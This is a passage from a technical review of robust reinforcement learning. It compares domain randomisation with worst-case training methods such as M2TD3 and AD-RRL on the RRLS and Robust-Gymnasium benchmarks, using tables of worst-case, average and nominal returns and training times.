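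The update also shares the limitations of a KL ball, so it has no effect in a deterministic simulator. A very flexible network can fit every recorded transition exactly, which removes the effect of τ. In practice, the update may also respond to the wrong kind of randomness, because the targets vary with the policy's random actions as well as with the dynamics.

### Two benchmark suites

Neither of the two main benchmark suites includes an expectile method in its published comparisons, and they test very different things.

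RRLS covers six simulated robots. A designer can vary up to three physical parameters at once, or up to two for the pendulum. The suite evaluates trained policies on a uniform grid over the parameter ranges, taking the lowest score as the worst case and the mean as the average case. The ranges are wide. For example, the mass of Ant's front left leg can vary from 0.01 to 3, with a default of 0.04, and HalfCheetah's friction from 0.1 to 4, with a default of 0.4. A second group of tasks applies forces to parts of the body, as in RARL.

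*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduced Robust-Gymnasium, a set of more than 60 tasks, including some with robot arms, hands and teams of robots. Its disturbances can affect observations, rewards, actions or the environment, at every step or only occasionally. They may be random or adversarial, and in one version a language model receives the robot's state and outputs a misleading one. This disturbance lowered PPO's reward on Ant more than uniform random noise did.

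Most of these tests do not concern the transition kernel. Two that concern it change gravity and wind for Ant and body lengths for Hopper. In those tests, OMPO, which was designed for shifting dynamics, did much worse than in a constant environment. Gu and colleagues usually report performance in the original environment and present their results mainly as training curves. They tested neither M2TD3 nor domain randomisation under that name, so results on the suite do not yet show whether worst-case training over kernels is worthwhile.

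One of their findings does support training on varied conditions. As noise in the observations or actions increased, PPO's reward on HalfCheetah fell more slowly when PPO had trained with the noise than when the noise appeared only after training.

### Domain randomisation against worst-case training

RRLS gives the clearest direct comparison. Zouitine and colleagues built every method on TD3 with the same network sizes, trained each for five million steps, and repeated each run ten times. The table gives raw scores with three uncertain parameters per robot.

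| Robot | TD3, worst case | Domain randomisation, worst case | M2TD3, worst case | Domain randomisation, average | M2TD3, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −124 | 20 | 2,323 | 7,501 | 5,577 |
| HalfCheetah | −546 | 2,211 | 2,032 | 6,170 | 4,001 |
| Hopper | 69 | 245 | 274 | 1,688 | 1,193 |
| Humanoid, standing up | 64,577 | 64,887 | 71,901 | 110,940 | 109,598 |
| Walker | 114 | 1,318 | 2,214 | 4,611 | 4,311 |

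M2TD3 has a better worst case than domain randomisation on four of the five robots, but the runs vary so much that only the gain on Ant is clear. The difference is almost ten standard errors on Ant, just under two on Walker and less than one on the other three robots. Domain randomisation's advantage in the average is more consistent. Its average is 34% higher on Ant, 54% higher on HalfCheetah and 41% higher on Hopper, and all three differences are more than four standard errors.

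On Ant, domain randomisation averages 7,501 over the range but earns almost nothing at its worst setting. M2TD3 averages about 1,900 less, but its worst case is about 2,300 higher. That could be a good trade for a robot that may leave the factory with any of these masses, if one failure is very expensive. On HalfCheetah, M2TD3 averages over 2,100 less and gains nothing in the worst case. Zouitine and colleagues suggest that this robot is so stable that cautious value estimates are unnecessary. Another possible explanation is that the max-min objective is hard to optimise, as in the earlier tests of M2TD3 on this robot.

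Those earlier tests, on 19 tasks, showed the same overall pattern. Tanabe and colleagues also tried a "soft" version of M2TD3 that optimises less strictly for the worst case to protect average performance. On HalfCheetah with three uncertain parameters, its worst-case score is 65% above M2TD3's and 40% above domain randomisation's, according to the IWOCS paper by Zouitine and colleagues. Optimising less strictly for the worst case can apparently make worst-case performance easier to improve.

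The same list shows how much the results depend on the experiment. M2TD3's worst-case score on Ant with three uncertain masses is listed as 0.10, apparently in thousands, which would make it about 100. In RRLS, the score is 2,323. Different training lengths may explain some of the gap, because worst-case methods often learn slowly. On Walker in RRLS, TD3 and domain randomisation improved quickly at the start, while RARL settled only near the end of the five million steps.

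The other adversarial methods did less well. Domain randomisation had a better worst case than RARL on three of the five robots and a better average on all five. An action-robust method based on the work of Tessler and colleagues had a lower worst case than plain TD3 on every robot. Training against disturbances to its own motors apparently did not prepare it for changes in mass and friction.

RRLS leaves out methods that learn the worst case from the nominal kernel alone. Zouitine and colleagues say that such methods perform worse because they cannot use transitions from the rest of the uncertainty set, but the suite's experiments don't test this claim. Kim and Sreenath made one of the few direct comparisons, a quadrotor test in which RAPO did better than PPO with domain randomisation. But RAPO used several simulators, so it was not restricted to one nominal kernel either.

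### Ordinary performance and training time

Foffano and colleagues also measured returns in the unmodified simulator after 1.5 million steps of training. CPPO is a version of PPO that constrains the CVaR of its return. PolyGRAD is the diffusion method that AD-RRL extends with adversarial guidance.

| Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker | Reacher | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,999 | 2,408 | 1,894 | −5.2 | 30 minutes, laptop |
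| PPO with domain randomisation | 2,316 | 2,429 | 2,385 | −15.8 | 30 minutes, laptop |
| CPPO | 2,596 | 2,173 | 2,164 | −6.1 | 30 minutes, laptop |
| M2TD3 | 362 | 3,117 | 2,948 | −21.3 | 2 to 3.5 hours, laptop |
| PolyGRAD | 3,347 | 3,879 | 3,489 | −4.5 | 62 hours, data-centre GPU |
| AD-RRL | 3,280 | 4,126 | 4,358 | −4.0 | 92 hours, data-centre GPU |

The loss in ordinary performance is the best nominal return minus the robust policy's nominal return. In the three-state example it is 0.47. In this table, domain randomisation clearly reduces PPO's performance only on Reacher, where the motors' strength varied tenfold during training. PPO also scores lower with domain randomisation on Hopper, but the difference is within the variation between runs. M2TD3's result on Hopper looks like failed training rather than caution, because doubling the number of steps did not help.

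On HalfCheetah and Walker, M2TD3 scored higher than PPO in the environment PPO was trained in. No policy can beat the nominal optimum under the nominal kernel, so such results, like ADARL's and those of Tessler and colleagues, show that ordinary training stopped short of that optimum. They do not show that robustness requires no sacrifice in nominal return. M2TD3 also builds on TD3 rather than PPO, which may account for much of its lead.

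PolyGRAD is a fairer comparison for AD-RRL. Relative to PolyGRAD, AD-RRL's adversarial guidance improved the nominal return most clearly on Reacher and perhaps on Walker, but made no clear difference on Hopper and HalfCheetah. The guidance lengthened training by about half, and most of AD-RRL's training time comes from the diffusion model. AD-RRL took about 180 times as long to train as PPO with domain randomisation, even though it ran on much faster hardware. M2TD3 took four to seven times as long as PPO with domain randomisation on the same laptop.
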